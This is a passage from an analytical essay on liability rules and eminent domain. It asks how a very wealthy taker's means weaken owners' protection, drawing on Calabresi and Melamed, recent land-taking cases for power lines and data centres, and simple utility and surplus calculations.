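# Liability rules and very rich takers: when compensation lets wealth override ownership

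## What is a liability rule, and what does it let a taker do?

A liability rule lets one party take or destroy what belongs to another, without the owner's consent, by paying a price that a court or other public body sets. Eminent domain, the power of governments to force a sale of land, works this way. So does much of the law of accidents and pollution, where the person who causes harm owes money for it but doesn't need permission beforehand. The term comes from law and economics, which studies how legal rules affect the use of resources. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes liability rules as one of three ways to protect what people have. Because payment replaces consent under a liability rule, an owner's security depends partly on how much of a burden the payment is for the taker, and a very rich taker may hardly notice it.

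A family in Coweta County, Georgia, recently faced such a rule. The electricity company Georgia Power wrote that it needed their land for new transmission lines. Ansley Brown had grown up in the house, and the family planned to pass it on to her young daughter. According to WSB-TV's *As power grid expands to meet demands, some Georgians forced to sell*, the company has a third party appraise each property and makes an opening offer of 125% of market value. Owners in the county replied that this would not buy them a similar home in a similar place. They may refuse every offer, but Georgia law then lets the company take the home by eminent domain. The company says that this is incredibly rare and that it acquires more than 99% of the properties it needs each year by agreement. Those agreements are voluntary only in a thin sense, since each owner bargains knowing that the company can take the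 property after a refusal. In July 2026 the family described its own sale as forced, and as theft, in CBS News' *Georgia family says they're forced to sell home* (2026).

### Three ways to protect an entitlement

When two people want incompatible things, such as noise and quiet, the law must side with one of them or let the stronger one win. The person it sides with has an *entitlement*, which is a legally protected claim to have something, to use it or to be free from it. A person can have an entitlement to a house, to silence or to clean air.

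The law must decide both who holds an entitlement and how to protect it. Under a *property rule*, the entitlement passes only with the owner's consent, at a price the owner accepts. The state decides who owns the thing but never has to work out what it is worth. Under a *liability rule*, another party may take or destroy the entitlement by paying an officially set price, even if the owner would have asked for more. Under an *inalienability rule*, the owner may not sell the entitlement.

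Property, liability and inalienability rules can all protect the same house. Calabresi and Melamed use the example of a house owned by a man called Taney. If his neighbour Marshall wants to buy it, a property rule lets Taney refuse for any reason or none. If the government wants the land, Taney has only the protection of a liability rule. If Taney is drunk or incompetent when he agrees to sell to Marshall, an inalienability rule blocks the sale. Which rule protects a house therefore depends on who wants it and in what circumstances. The Browns' house had property-rule protection against nearly everyone, but not against Georgia Power.

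The taker need not acquire anything. For example, a factory that pollutes the air next door destroys its neighbour's clean air, and the 1972 article develops its scheme using this kind of dispute. Either the neighbour or the polluter can hold the entitlement, and either a property rule or a liability rule can protect it, so there are four possible rules.

| Rule | Who holds the entitlement | Protection | What the other side can do |
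|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbour, to clean air | Property rule | The polluter must stop unless the neighbour agrees to sell |
| 2 | Neighbour, to clean air | Liability rule | The polluter may carry on if it pays damages that a court sets |
| 3 | Polluter, to pollute | Property rule | The neighbour can end the pollution only by buying the polluter out at the polluter's price |
| 4 | Polluter, to pollute | Liability rule | The neighbour may stop the pollution by paying compensation that a court sets |

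Lawyers already knew the first three rules. Rule 4 was new to the scholarship, though an Arizona court reached a very similar result at about the same time, as Krier and Schwab (1995) recount in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*. A developer named Del Webb had expanded a retirement community to within 500 feet of Spur Industries' cattle feedlots, and then sued over the flies and the smell. The court ordered Spur to move and Del Webb to pay a reasonable amount towards the cost. This does not fit rule 4 exactly, because Del Webb had no choice about paying. Under a true liability rule, the taker can either pay the official price and take, or keep its money and leave things as they are. Krier and Schwab describe rule 2 as a sale that the polluter can choose to force on the resident.

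### Guidacres and the holdouts

A legal system might let a taker pay compensation instead of getting the owner's consent because an owner's veto causes trouble when a project needs many owners to agree at once. For most goods, the law keeps the veto, which seems the natural way to protect an owner.

The textbook example is a tract of land that Calabresi and Melamed call Guidacres. It consists of 1,000 identical parcels with 1,000 owners, and a neighbouring town of 100,000 people would like a park there. Each owner's *reservation price*, the lowest price at which she would sell voluntarily, is $8,000, which adds up to $8 million for the whole tract. The citizens would pay $100 each on average, so the town's *willingness to pay*, the most money it would give for the park, is $10 million. The $2 million difference is the *surplus*, the gain from the transfer measured in money. Any total price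 between $8 million and $10 million would leave both sides better off by their own judgment.

The town may still fail to get its park. Only the owner knows what a parcel is worth to her, and she can guess that the town would pay more than $8,000 for it. Suppose that 999 owners agree to sell at that price, for a total of $7,992,000. The last owner can then ask for up to $2,008,000 before the park costs more than the town thinks it is worth, so every owner would like to be the last to sell. An owner who refuses or delays in order to capture more of the surplus is a *holdout*. Even modest demands from holdouts can stop the project. If each of the thousand owners asks for $10,001, the total passes $10 million and the town gives up, although every owner would have gained by selling at $9,000.

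A liability rule solves this by removing each owner's veto. A public body values the parcels and imposes a price, called the *award*. If the award is between $8,000 and $10,000 a parcel, the town pays and the park gets built. An owner gains nothing by overstating her price, because the town can take her parcel without her consent.

The buyers can also prevent a deal. Suppose the owners are all relatives who agree to sell for $8 million. Some citizens may still claim to care little for parks, hoping that their neighbours will pay, and the town may fail to raise the money. The remedy is again a collective valuation, this time through a tax on each citizen's estimated benefit. Even a successful private bargain may cost more than a collective valuation. The 1972 article supposes that it would take $1 million to keep freeloaders out of the park and $500,000 of advertising and cocktail parties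 to get the owners to reveal their true prices. The park would still be worth building at a total of $9.5 million, but the town would have saved money if officials could have valued everything for less than $1.5 million.

Guidacres became the standard case for liability rules because it isolates the conditions in which they work well. There are many sellers, the project is all or nothing, and haggling can destroy a real gain. Liability rules also suit accidents, but for a different reason. A driver cannot negotiate in advance with everyone he might hit, so requiring consent first would in effect forbid driving and many other activities worth their risks.

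The example is neat partly because it assumes we know what the land is worth to its owner, which no court can observe. Suppose Taney owns one of the parcels and says it is worth $12,000 to him, though his neighbours have sold identical ones for $10,000. He may be bluffing, or he may be attached to the place. Officials cannot tell, so eminent domain pays what the land is worth "objectively", even though this will overpay some owners and underpay others. If Taney does value the land at $12,000, an award of $10,000 leaves him $2,000 short. A taker willing to pay $11,000 will still take the land at that price, and the transfer produces a net loss of $1,000. Under a liability rule, the taker compares its willingness to pay with the award, so the owner's reservation price affects its decision only to the extent that the award reflects it.

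Even "objective" value can be disputed. In Grant County, Washington, a public utility sued to condemn parts of nine owners' properties for a power line that will serve a cluster of data centres, and the owners asked the court to dismiss the suit. The utility's appraisal put one of the affected homes at $191,000, nearly $600,000 below the figure from the owner's appraiser, according to Kim in *WA utility can take land for data center power lines, judge rules*. The judge held in August 2026 that the utility may take the land it needs. She did not decide whether it had followed the state's negotiation and appraisal procedures, since in her view a failure to do so would not invalidate the taking. She left the price to a jury. The owners have appealed, but the ruling works like a liability rule, because once the taker has the power to take, the owner can argue only about the amount.

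### The legal route and the money

Calabresi and Melamed explain why the law does not simply charge a thief the value of what he took. Doing so would turn every property rule into a liability rule, and a thief's willingness to pay an official estimate is no evidence that he values the thing more than its owner does. Unlike a driver who causes an accident, the thief knew what he wanted and whose it was, so he could have made an offer. Criminal law therefore punishes him beyond the value of the goods, to deter people from turning property rules into liability rules whenever it suits them.

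A taker therefore needs both a legal rule that lets it take without consent and the means to pay the award. Wealth by itself provides only the means to pay.

Money alone does not always get a buyer the land, as a case in Mason County, Kentucky, shows. An unnamed company, reportedly a major artificial intelligence firm, wanted about half of a family's 1,200 acres for a data centre. Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*, reports that the company offered Ida Huddleston $60,000 an acre and her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000, which is eight to ten times the roughly $6,000 that farmland in the county sells for. They kept the farm. Georgia Power, by contrast, opens at one and a quarter times the appraised value and can end up with the house even if the owner refuses. However, a public body seems to have been involved on the buying side in Kentucky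 too. Bare briefly signed a contract, partly because she feared eminent domain, and by the family's account in Hindustan Times' *In 2025, an AI data center plan put a Kentucky family’s farmland*, the contract was with the county's industrial development authority. The company assembled its site from owners who were willing to sell, and the data centre, if built, will stand next to the farm.

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets governments take land only for "public use" and with "just compensation". Governments can delegate the power to private companies such as electricity and water suppliers, on terms that differ by state (Walayat, 2026, *Power companies are using eminent domain to seize land for data centers*). In April 2026, a Georgia appeals court ruled that a railroad may use this power to take a strip of land from four families, though a stay is still blocking the taking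 (The Georgia Sun, *Georgia court says railroad can take family land*). The Supreme Court read "public use" most broadly in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), which let a city seize homes for private development around a Pfizer facility. Forty-five states responded with reform laws. A technology company that wants a farm for its own building will therefore often need the farmer's consent, while the utility that runs a power line to the building may be able to take land without the owner's consent.

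Pollution is a less visible way to take property, and it requires no delegated power. When a court finds that a factory is a nuisance but thinks it too useful to shut down, it may award damages and refuse an injunction. The factory can then, in effect, take its neighbours' property as long as it compensates them. Most private buyers, however rich, have no comparable way to get a house whose owner will not sell.

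When a taker does have a legal route, the award it must pay restrains it. Georgia Power says there has to be a limit to what it pays, because the cost ends up on its customers' bills. The town beside Guidacres will drop its park if the awards come to more than $10 million. But the most a party will pay for something depends on its wealth as well as on how badly it wants the thing. A taker far richer than the town might want the land less than the citizens do and still consider $10 million trivial. If such a taker also had the legal route, no owner could refuse it and no ordinary award would deter it.

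## What did Calabresi and Melamed say about the distribution of wealth?

Calabresi and Melamed treat the distribution of wealth as a reason for choosing one legal rule over another, though they never discuss a taker so rich that no award matters to it. They sort the reasons for favouring one party in a dispute into economic efficiency, distributional goals and "other justice reasons", and admit they can find little to put in the last group. Most later writers took up only the efficiency analysis, but the rest bears more directly on very rich takers, because an efficiency test measures what people want by what they would pay.

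### What counts as efficient depends on who starts out rich

Calabresi and Melamed call an allocation efficient when no further change would help the winners so much that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Suppose Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence. Economists following Ronald Coase had argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favoured. Calabresi and Melamed agree, but add that which arrangement they reach may depend on whom the law favours, because how much Marshall will pay for silence depends on how much money he has, and the entitlement is itself a form of wealth.

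Suppose noisy evenings are worth $1,000 to Taney whether or not he owns the right to make noise. Marshall is poor and could pay at most $600 for silence. If he already owned the right to silence, he would be that much richer and might refuse to sell it for less than $1,500. The noise therefore goes on if the law favours Taney, because Marshall cannot afford to buy him out. If the law favours Marshall, the evenings stay quiet because Taney cannot meet his price. Both outcomes are efficient. The outcome would be the same under either rule only if the two men's desires for noise and silence did not vary with wealth.

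Each distribution of wealth has its own efficient outcomes. Calabresi and Melamed warn in a note that an efficient outcome under one distribution is not necessarily better than an inefficient outcome under another. The $2 million surplus at Guidacres likewise depends on how much wealth the townspeople and the owners have.

### Wealth in general, and particular goods

The distributional criterion has two parts, and the first concerns who is richer and who is poorer overall. Calabresi and Melamed argue that every society has preferences about this. Some are widely shared, such as a preference for equality or, in other societies, for caste. Others rest on incentives, such as the belief that producers should do well because their work eventually benefits everyone. Many are quite particular, such as the view that silence lovers are worthier than noise lovers.

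Entitlements affect the distribution of wealth even when everyone starts with the same amount of money. If the law lets people make noise, the would-be noisemaker is immediately better off than the hermit next door. The method of handing out an entitlement also matters. A country can leave people free from military service and pay them to join up, or it can require everyone to serve and let each person buy his way out. Free entitlements do not always favour the poor, because each has a converse that somebody else must then buy. The effect depends on how much rich and poor people want the entitlement or its converse.

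The second part concerns *merit goods*, which a society does not want allocated simply by ability to pay. The economist Richard Musgrave introduced the idea in 1959 to explain why governments subsidise goods like basic education and housing for the poor. According to Desmarais-Tremblay, in *Calabresi on Merit Goods*, Calabresi and Musgrave taught a seminar together at Harvard in the spring of 1970, and Melamed was a student in it. In the article that followed, Calabresi and Melamed give education, clothes and bodily integrity as examples. A society that wants everyone to have at least a minimum of such a good will usually start by giving people an entitlement to it. If it considers that minimum essential regardless of people's own preferences, it will also forbid them to sell the entitlement.

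But a ban on sales is often unnecessary. Where buying and selling an entitlement is very expensive, people tend to keep what the law first gives them, so the initial grant protects the good almost as well as inalienability would. Calabresi and Melamed do not say so, but a take-and-pay rule can remove this protection, because a liability rule is meant to spare the taker the cost of bargaining. If the difficulty of bargaining was what kept a merit good in poor people's hands, they are left with only the compensation.

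### Redistribution through the award

Calabresi and Melamed say that efficiency is probably the most common reason for having liability rules, as in the Guidacres example. Distribution usually enters afterwards. Once officials have to set a price anyway, they can consider who should be richer, and Calabresi and Melamed believe that officials do. They write that compensation for both accidents and eminent domain has clearly varied with society's distributive goals, and that no one can readily explain it as an estimate of what the owner would have sold for.

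A liability rule can sometimes also achieve a combination of efficiency and redistribution that a property rule could reach only at great cost. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a factory that burns cheap coal. Its smoke pollutes a very wealthy part of town, its workers earn low wages, and poor people buy most of what it makes. The example assumes that society would prefer wealth to be more equal. It has no numbers, so this report assumes that cleaner coal would cost the factory $1 million a year. The table shows the outcome under each of the four rules if the smoke did the homeowners $1.5 million or only $600,000 of harm. It assumes that awards are accurate and that there are too many homeowners for private bargains to succeed.

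| Rule | Harm of $1.5 million | Harm of $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the homeowners can stop the smoke | The factory buys cleaner coal for $1 million | The factory buys cleaner coal anyway, at a net loss to society of $400,000 |
| 2: the factory may pollute if it pays damages | The factory buys cleaner coal, which costs less than the damages | The factory keeps polluting and pays $600,000 |
| 3: the factory may pollute freely | The smoke continues, at a net loss to society of $500,000 | The smoke continues and the homeowners bear the harm |
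| 4: the homeowners may stop the smoke if they pay compensation | The homeowners pay $1 million and come out $500,000 ahead | The homeowners leave the factory alone and bear the harm |

When the harm is large, rules 1, 2 and 4 all lead to cleaner coal, but they differ in who pays. Under rules 1 and 2 the factory pays, and it may cut output or close, which hurts its workers and customers. Calabresi and Melamed call the distributional effects of rule 1 disastrous. Rule 3 protects the workers' incomes but leaves the wealthy homeowners with smoke that they would gladly pay to remove if they could organise. Only rule 4 cleans the air at the expense of the homeowners, who benefit from it and can afford it.

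Under rule 4, though, the wealthy homeowners are the takers. In the article's best-known case for combining efficiency with equality, rich people take and pay, and poor people are better off than if the factory had to clean up at its own expense. This is possible because the homeowners can only make the factory change its coal, and money fully replaces what it loses. If they could instead pay to close the factory, its owners would get the compensation and the workers would lose their jobs.

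Calabresi and Melamed say that one could build an equally good example for any of the four rules. They concede that rule 4 would be hard to run, because someone must decide on behalf of all the homeowners, assess the factory's costs, and divide the bill among people who have an incentive to understate how much the smoke bothers them. They expect political bodies to manage this more often than courts do.

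Even the strongest protection does not always help the poor. In another of Calabresi and Melamed's examples, the citizens of a town have an entitlement to clean water that they may not sell to a chemical factory. The official reason might be that they will be happier in the long run with clean beaches, but the effect might be to preserve a resort for the very wealthy while the townspeople go without work.

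A court can also redistribute by changing the size of the award, as the article's note 61 explains. If the victims of pollution are poor, a court applying rule 2 could deliberately set damages above its estimate of the harm. Under rule 4, it could pay the factory's owners less than cleaner coal costs them. Calabresi and Melamed see obvious disadvantages in this. Ad hoc decisions are always troublesome, they write, and especially so when a judge uses a quarrel between two parties to address a much wider inequality. Yet they do not rule it out, since systematic programmes can sometimes misallocate resources even more. (Whether taxes would do the job better later became a large debate of its own.)

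The adjustment in note 61 depends on how poor the victims are. A higher award gives them more money, but whether it also makes the taker hesitate depends on what the taker can afford, which Calabresi and Melamed do not discuss in the note.

### The taker who can always pay

Calabresi and Melamed begin with a warning about unequal power. If Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall, who is bigger, wants a cabbage, Marshall will get it unless the state intervenes. In note 5, they explain that "bigger" refers to the sum of a person's resources, including the brains and brawn of his gang, and not just his size.

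A property rule prevents Marshall, the bigger man, from taking Taney's cabbages without consent. A liability rule restores some of Marshall's advantage, because it lets him take the cabbages if he pays for them, and money is one of his resources. Taney is still far better off than he would be with no law, since he at least gets paid. But whether he keeps his cabbages now depends on Marshall's budget as well as on the state.

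Criminal law charges a thief more than the value of the goods partly because thieves often escape. If the police catch one thief in four, a fine of $4,000 for stealing a $1,000 painting makes the expected cost of the theft equal to the painting's value. Calabresi and Melamed argue that the penalty should be higher still, and that it should exceed the painting's value even if the police caught every thief. They say the law must add "an undefinable kicker" to each case to deter people from choosing a liability rule for themselves.

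Calabresi and Melamed offer no method for setting the kicker. It has to be large enough that a would-be thief would rather make the owner an offer, and a sum large enough for most people may be too small for a billionaire. Prison largely avoids this problem because it takes away time rather than money. The kicker also applies only to people who take property illegally. It doesn't protect the Browns in Georgia, because a company with the power of eminent domain owes only the compensation award.

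Note 69 considers a poor thief, who often cannot pay for what he took and may have stolen it for that reason. Such a person is usually called *judgment-proof*, meaning that he has too few assets to pay the damages a court orders. If society insisted on a liability rule for him, it would have to compensate the owner out of public funds. The thief would not bear the cost and would have little reason to stop.

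The article has no matching analysis of a taker who can always pay, although he may not feel the cost either. The two cases differ somewhat, because a rich taker compensates the owner himself and the public loses nothing. If the award truly matched the owner's reservation price, the efficiency test would give no reason to deter him, because every taking he chose would create a surplus. The problem arises when the award falls short of that price, as it ordinarily does. A very rich taker will find a low award too expensive less often than a taker with a limited budget, and the owner bears the shortfall each time he goes ahead.

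Calabresi and Melamed came close to this question once, in note 72, where they remark that one might link the severity of criminal sanctions to the wealth of the criminal or of the victim. They call this a fruitful subject but say it is outside the scope of their article.

Their framework does limit rich takers in one important way. Where the parties can bargain without great expense, Calabresi and Melamed see no efficiency reason to allow intentional takings, and they recommend property rules backed by injunctions or criminal penalties. A billionaire who wants a particular house can make its owner an offer, so on their account he has no claim to a liability rule. The case for letting him take and pay becomes plausible only where bargaining is too difficult, as with Guidacres or road accidents.

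### An award can say how easily things should change hands

Scholars who built on the article mostly asked which rules were efficient in which circumstances, "to Calabresi's dismay", as Kennedy and Fisher (2006) write in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*. Calabresi is partly responsible. He repeatedly described distributive outcomes as decisive but, as Geistfeld (2024) observes in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, never fully developed the approach.

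Calabresi (2014), in *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, argues that many economists made a related mistake when they treated the liability rule as a substitute for the market, with the award standing in for the price of a free sale. He accepts that awards sometimes work this way, but says that at other times they express a collective decision about how readily an entitlement should change hands. He therefore thinks "price" is a misleading word for an award and suggests "assessment" instead.

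Officials who want a kind of taking to be rare, but don't want to make it a crime, can set the award far above market value. Very high punitive damages can make an entitlement nearly inalienable without formally forbidding its transfer. During the *Kelo* argument, a Supreme Court justice raised the milder option of paying homeowners a premium. Officials who want takings to be easier can set the award below market value. Calabresi suspects that this partly explains why courts so often refuse to compensate people for purely emotional harm.

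Calabresi tells a family legend about a great-uncle who owned land outside Bologna and kept it as farmland, although he could have sold it to developers for much more. He may have expected its value to grow faster than interest on the proceeds, or he may just have enjoyed being a landowner. When the authorities took the land for an airport, Italian law gave him only its value as farmland, which was meagre. The great-uncle, an economist, saw this as another example of law made without understanding economics. Calabresi suggests that the rule may have had a purpose. If owners keep land in "lordly" idleness at their own risk, they have a reason to sell or develop it. He recognises this as a policy without saying that it was wise.

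In Bologna the low award hurt a large landowner and helped a public project, but the same rule would hurt a smallholder if the party with the power to take were rich. A high award of four times the market value might stop a town from taking a house, but a taker with a thousand times the town's money might pay it without hesitation. If a society sets the award to reflect how reluctant it is to see homes change hands, the same figure will strongly deter one taker and barely deter another. Calabresi does not discuss this, although he notes with interest that some European countries tie fines to personal wealth.

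### Goods that people should not get just by being rich

In *The Future of Law and Economics* (2016), Calabresi returned to merit goods and divided them into two overlapping classes. The first contains goods that many people do not want anyone to price at all, with human life as the main example. The second contains goods that many people find highly undesirable to allocate by the existing distribution of wealth. They object to "the capacity of the rich to outbid the poor", as Calabresi puts it in a passage that Desmarais-Tremblay quotes.

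Calabresi's examples of the second class include body parts, military service, influence over elections, and basic levels of education, medical care and housing. Most people today would resent the Civil War practice of paying to avoid the draft. One alternative he proposed, described in a Cato Institute review of the book, would tax the richest heavily for not serving and pay the poor to serve.

By 2016, the power of wealth to decide who gets something had become a category of its own, which was a change from 1972. The 1972 article presented merit goods as a minimum that everyone should have. Notes 50 and 51 mentioned a wealthy man who might pay someone for a chance at his heart, and bans on sales that poverty drives people to make. But the article classed the reasons for such bans as efficiency reasons that arise because wealth is badly distributed.

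Calabresi still describes the objection as an economist would, counting as a cost the suffering of other people who see the market allocate such goods. He also thinks that protecting these goods makes larger fortunes tolerable. Many people accept inequality because they believe it gives others a reason to produce, and they accept more of it when wealth cannot buy everything.

Critics doubt that this explains very much. The New York Review of Books review of the book argues that most of the examples fail. American agencies openly price lives, at about $9 million each when the review appeared in 2016, to decide how strict safety rules should be. Wealthy Americans may buy private schooling and the best doctors, and nobody is trying to stop them. The review argues that people want a decent minimum for everyone. It adds that being offended by other people's bargains is a poor reason to forbid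 them, since someone is offended by almost everything. Desmarais-Tremblay is friendlier but similarly argues that mental suffering cannot show which objections deserve a response. He thinks it would be better to give reasons, such as the dignity of a person who might otherwise sell an organ. Calabresi has conceded that not every moral cost should count, and that choosing which ones do is a political matter.

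If people only want everyone to have a decent home, an award large enough to buy another decent home answers their objection to a family's forced sale, however rich the taker is. If they object to wealth deciding who lives where, the award does not answer it. A liability rule is then worse in this respect than an ordinary market, because a rich taker with the legal power can get things that are not for sale, as well as outbid the poor for things that are.

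## When does a taker's wealth change what it takes?

Under a liability rule, a taker takes when it is willing to pay more than the award. Its wealth therefore affects what it takes only if more money would make it willing to pay more. Wealth usually has this effect on a person who wants a house to live in or a quiet view, but mostly not on a firm that wants the same land for the profit it will earn there.

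### The smallest gain that makes an award worth paying

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to a person the more dollars he has. A common way to express this is with a logarithm. Suppose that a person's *utility*, a number that stands for how well off he is, equals ln(W), where W is his wealth. Suppose too that owning a particular house would add an amount u to his utility. If he pays P for it, his utility becomes ln(W − P) + u. The most he would pay is the price that leaves him exactly as well off as before:

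ln(W − P) + u = ln(W), which gives P = W(1 − e^(−u))

For a given u, willingness to pay is a fixed share of wealth. If u is 0.1, the share is about 9.5%. Someone with $1 million would then pay up to $95,000 for the house, and someone with $1 billion would pay up to $95 million.

A taker who must pay an award, D, takes the house only if what it adds to his life, u, is greater than what he loses by paying, −ln(1 − D/W), where W is his wealth. The table shows this threshold for an award of $400,000. The last column shows what the same share of wealth would be for a person with $1 million.

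| Taker's wealth | Smallest gain that justifies the taking | Equivalent sacrifice for a person with $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.51 | $400,000 |
| $10 million | 0.041 | $40,000 |
| $100 million | 0.004 | $4,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.0004 | $400 |
| $1 trillion | 0.0000004 | 40 cents |

The millionaire has to want the house enough to give up two fifths of his wealth. The person with $1 trillion needs to want it only about as much as a millionaire wants something that costs 40 cents. Raising the award does not help much. Doubling it to $800,000 raises the millionaire's threshold to 1.61, but the trillionaire's to only 0.0000008.

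These figures assume that the taker is a person who wants the house for himself, can spend all his wealth, and takes nothing else (taking many things at once can also change the price). The logarithm is itself a guess about how people value extra money. Liscow (2018), in *Is Efficiency Biased?*, calls it a standard assumption in the economics of public finance and says that surveys of income and happiness support it. It implies that willingness to pay doubles when wealth doubles. An analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Liscow cites, comes close to this, with the amount people will pay to avoid a risk of death rising by between 70% and 110% when their income doubles. But this evidence is about ordinary incomes and is a poor guide to how a trillionaire behaves. If the value of an extra dollar falls faster than the logarithm implies, the threshold falls faster too. If an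 extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, wealth makes no difference.

The middle column also compares different people's utility, and many economists doubt that anyone can do this, since nobody can observe utility directly. Without that comparison, we cannot say that the trillionaire wants the house less than the millionaire who leaves it alone. We can still show that wealth changes what a person takes, because someone whose tastes stay the same while he gets richer will start taking things he used to leave alone. We need to compare people only for the further claim that his takings are trivial to him and serious for the owners.

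The last assumption is that the house adds the same u however rich the taker is, but someone with twenty houses may not care much about a twenty-first. Liscow shows that more income raises a person's willingness to pay for a good as long as an extra dollar loses value to him faster than the good does. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth a thousandth as much to a billionaire as to a millionaire. The billionaire will therefore pay more for the house than the millionaire unless he cares less than a thousandth as much about it. That is quite possible for an ordinary house in a town he never visits, but much less likely for a house that blocks his view.

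### Who gets the surplus

A taker's wealth also affects how much the owner loses by not having a veto. Suppose the owner's reservation price is $500,000 and the taker would pay up to $600,000, so the transfer creates a surplus of $100,000. Under a property rule, they could agree on any price between the two figures, such as the midpoint of $550,000.

| | Price | Owner's gain | Taker's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
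| Negotiated sale | $550,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Award equal to the reservation price | $500,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Award below the reservation price | $400,000 | −$100,000 | $200,000 |

The house changes hands in all three cases and the two gains always add up to $100,000, so an efficiency test gives no reason to prefer one price over another. Duncan Kennedy's *Law-and-Economics from the Perspective of Critical Legal Studies* (1998) illustrates this with cement plants that pollute nearby homes. The residents would pay 10 to stop the pollution and the plants would want 20 to stop, so it is efficient for the pollution to continue. It continues whether the plants pay damages or pay nothing, so both rules pass the test even though they have opposite effects on who ends up with the money.

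The owner's share of a negotiated sale grows with the buyer's willingness to pay. If the billionaire who would pay $95 million split the surplus equally with an owner who would have sold her house for $500,000, she would get nearly $48 million. Under a liability rule, she gets $400,000 or $500,000 no matter who takes the house. An owner therefore loses most under a liability rule when the taker is very rich and wants the thing for its own sake. The Kentucky farmers who kept their land were dealing with a buyer that could not take it without their consent. It is debatable whether the homeowner would deserve $48 million, since she did nothing to earn it except own a house that a billionaire happened to want.

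In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asks why the law should ever forbid an act if the person who does it compensates the victim. He defines full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. In the example that is $500,000, so the owner gains nothing and the taker keeps the whole surplus. Nozick objects that a system like this divides the benefits of exchange unfairly and arbitrarily, according to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. The owner would have shared in the gain if the taker had asked her to sell.

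The objection applies to poor takers as well as rich ones, though a rich taker often has a larger surplus to keep. Its persuasiveness seems to depend on who the taker is. If the town takes Guidacres for exactly $8,000 a parcel, the citizens also keep the whole surplus, but that comes to $20 each for 100,000 people, who get a public park. It is harder to justify letting one billionaire keep the whole surplus.

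Nozick's definition also protects owners a little less than it first appears to. He tentatively assumes that the victim takes reasonable steps to limit her loss, so the taker owes only what a prudent person would still have lost. An owner who is too upset to look for another home until the last minute might receive "full" compensation and still be worse off.

*Resolving Nuisance Disputes* (Polinsky 1980) compared ordering a polluter to stop with making it pay damages. The two remedies are equivalent if the parties cooperate, courts have perfect information, and redistributing money costs nothing. Under those conditions, a government that disliked how the surplus in the example was divided could collect $50,000 from the taker and give it to the owner. Polinsky found that the remedies remain equivalent if the parties bargain strategically, but not if redistribution is also costly. In that case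 damages are better when there are many parties, but neither remedy is generally better when there are few. In the most realistic case, where courts also have poor information, neither remedy is always better, and Polinsky concluded that the usual presumption in favour of damages lacked support. A dispute between one rich taker and one homeowner involves few parties and a court that does not know what the house is worth to her, so on this analysis the court has no general reason to prefer awarding her damages to letting her block the taking.

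An award that is too low can also cause a transfer that should not happen, as with Taney's parcel at Guidacres. If the taker would pay at most $450,000 and the award is $400,000, the owner could pay him not to take the parcel, at any price between the $50,000 he would gain and the $100,000 she would lose. If she paid him $75,000, both would be better off than if he took the parcel, and the house would stay with the person who values it more. But she would have paid $75,000 to keep her own house, and she could do so only if she had the cash. Such payments would also encourage other people to threaten takings.

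Hylton (2005) argues in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again* that problems like these are the main reason for property rules, which protect the value an owner places on a thing even when no court can measure it. Without that protection, owners invest less in what they have and spend more on guarding it, and people have more reason to take from one another. Hylton still prefers a liability rule where bargaining is practically impossible and some takers value the thing more than its owner does. But value here is measured in money, so a rich enough person with even a slight personal wish for something will usually value it more than its owner does, and the second condition does little to limit him.

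### A firm does not pay more because it is rich

The argument so far assumes that the taker wants the thing itself, but many takers only want to make money from it. Suppose the profits a company would make from a piece of land have a present value of $450,000. The company will take the land if it must pay $400,000 in compensation, but not if it must pay $500,000, whether it has $1 million or $1 trillion. Paying $10 million because the company could easily afford it would waste its shareholders' money.

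Logarithmic utility does not make the taker's wealth matter when the taking brings in money. If a taker with wealth W pays an award of D and gains an amount of money G, it ends up with W − D + G. This is more than W exactly when G is greater than D, whatever W is. A billionaire values both the award and the gain at a thousandth of what a millionaire would, so the two effects cancel.

In Liscow's example, pollution from a factory forces the laundromat next door to buy a $10,000 air purifier, and the factory could prevent the pollution with $5,000 worth of scrubbers. A rich owner and a poor owner of the laundromat would each pay up to $10,000 to be rid of the pollution, because that is what it costs the business and both value a dollar of profit at one dollar. Liscow calls legal rules of this kind neutral and thinks they are common in disputes between businesses.

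This objection removes much of the worry about rich takers. Georgia Power, the railroad in Georgia and most polluting factories are businesses. Doubling Georgia Power's assets would not make it want the Browns' land more, because the land is worth to the company whatever the transmission line adds to its earnings. A firm that regularly paid more for things than they earned would not stay rich. When an award is too low, small and large companies have the same reason to exploit it, and the remedy is a more accurate award.

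The simplest exception concerns credit. Suppose two firms could each earn $600,000 from a property that they may take for $400,000, but one has only $100,000 and no bank will lend it the rest. Only the richer firm can take the property. Liscow notes that limits on borrowing and attitudes to risk can each reduce what a poor business would pay.

When a project is risky, the taker's wealth can strongly affect whether it goes ahead. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of bringing in $1 million and a 40% chance of bringing in nothing, and the taker must pay a $400,000 award whether or not it succeeds. Its average profit is $200,000. A sole trader with $500,000 and logarithmic utility would turn it down, because he would have a 40% chance of ending up with only $100,000. A billionaire with the same estimate of the project's average profit would accept, because losing $400,000 would hardly change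 his life. Large companies with many shareholders behave more like the billionaire.

Fixed costs also favour rich takers. If obtaining the legal power to take costs $3 million in lawyers, surveys and hearings, and each taking then earns $200,000 more than its award, a firm must complete more than fifteen takings to make a profit. With awards of $400,000 each, it needs over $9 million to do so. Owners who want to dispute an award face a similar problem, because a trial with expert appraisers may cost a family a large part of what it hopes to gain.

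Finally, some takers that look like businesses are really consumers. A founder who controls his company can use it to pursue projects he cares about, at least until the other shareholders stop him. Governments don't usually take land for profit either. The town next to Guidacres wants a park, and a richer town would pay more for the same park. An AI that held wealth to pursue a goal other than profit would also be a consumer. The distinction depends on whether the taker treats the thing as a way to get more money or as something to spend money on, and the taker's legal form is only a rough guide to this.

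### Is efficiency biased towards the rich?

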